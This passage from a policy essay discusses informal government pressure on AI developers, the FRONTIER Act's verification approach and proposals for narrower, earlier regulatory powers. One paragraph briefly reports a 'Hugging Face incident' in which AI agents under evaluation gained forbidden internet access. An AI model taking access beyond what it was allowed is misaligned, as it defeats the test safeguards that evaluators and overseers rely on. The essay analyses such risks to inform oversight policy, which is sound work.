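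Informal pressure is harder to limit through the wording of a rule. The government had voluntary testing agreements with large companies before the framework existed. In May, the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* noted that officials were not blocking releases but that reviews could affect how and when models were released. In June, OpenAI received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW. A company in that position may agree without asking what would happen if it refused, particularly after seeing a competitor lose its two newest models for almost three weeks.

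This kind of pressure can be useful when a model is dangerous, because it works quickly and the company can explain its objections in private. But it leaves no decision for a court to review, and it lets officials favour one company over another without giving reasons. The framework gives officials more influence by letting them help choose which partners get early access. One remedy would be to require officials to make any request for delay in writing, with a reason and an expiry date, and to send a copy to a congressional committee. The request could stay confidential.

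### Acting before the danger is imminent

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, helped develop the model of verification that the FRONTIER Act adopts. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but wants the government to have more tools to push companies to close gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

The Hugging Face incident supports its argument. Even if Commerce had learned of the agents' forbidden internet access in late May, when OpenAI staff did, it would have struggled to show an impending disaster with 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. A power reserved for catastrophes is badly suited to ordering the sensible response, which was to make OpenAI secure its test environment before running more evaluations.

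The counter-argument is that a wider power is easier to abuse. Anthropic's framework warns against "overbroad discretion", and the company's experience in June shows why a developer would worry. A secretary who could halt any run by judging its safeguards inadequate could punish a company for political reasons. The bill's high threshold makes this harder, though it also rules out some useful interventions.

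A legislature could give officials a narrower power that they could use earlier. It could publish a short list of faults, such as failing to protect model weights to a stated standard or running cyberattack tests on a network connected to the internet, and let officials order a developer to correct them by a fixed date. The developer could appeal, and officials could stop the affected work only if the developer missed the deadline. In the hypothetical training run, a notice on 24 January would leave 36 days before training starts on 1 March. Officials could inspect a data centre and order better locks in that time, but they could not find that a catastrophe was imminent, because the model would not yet exist.
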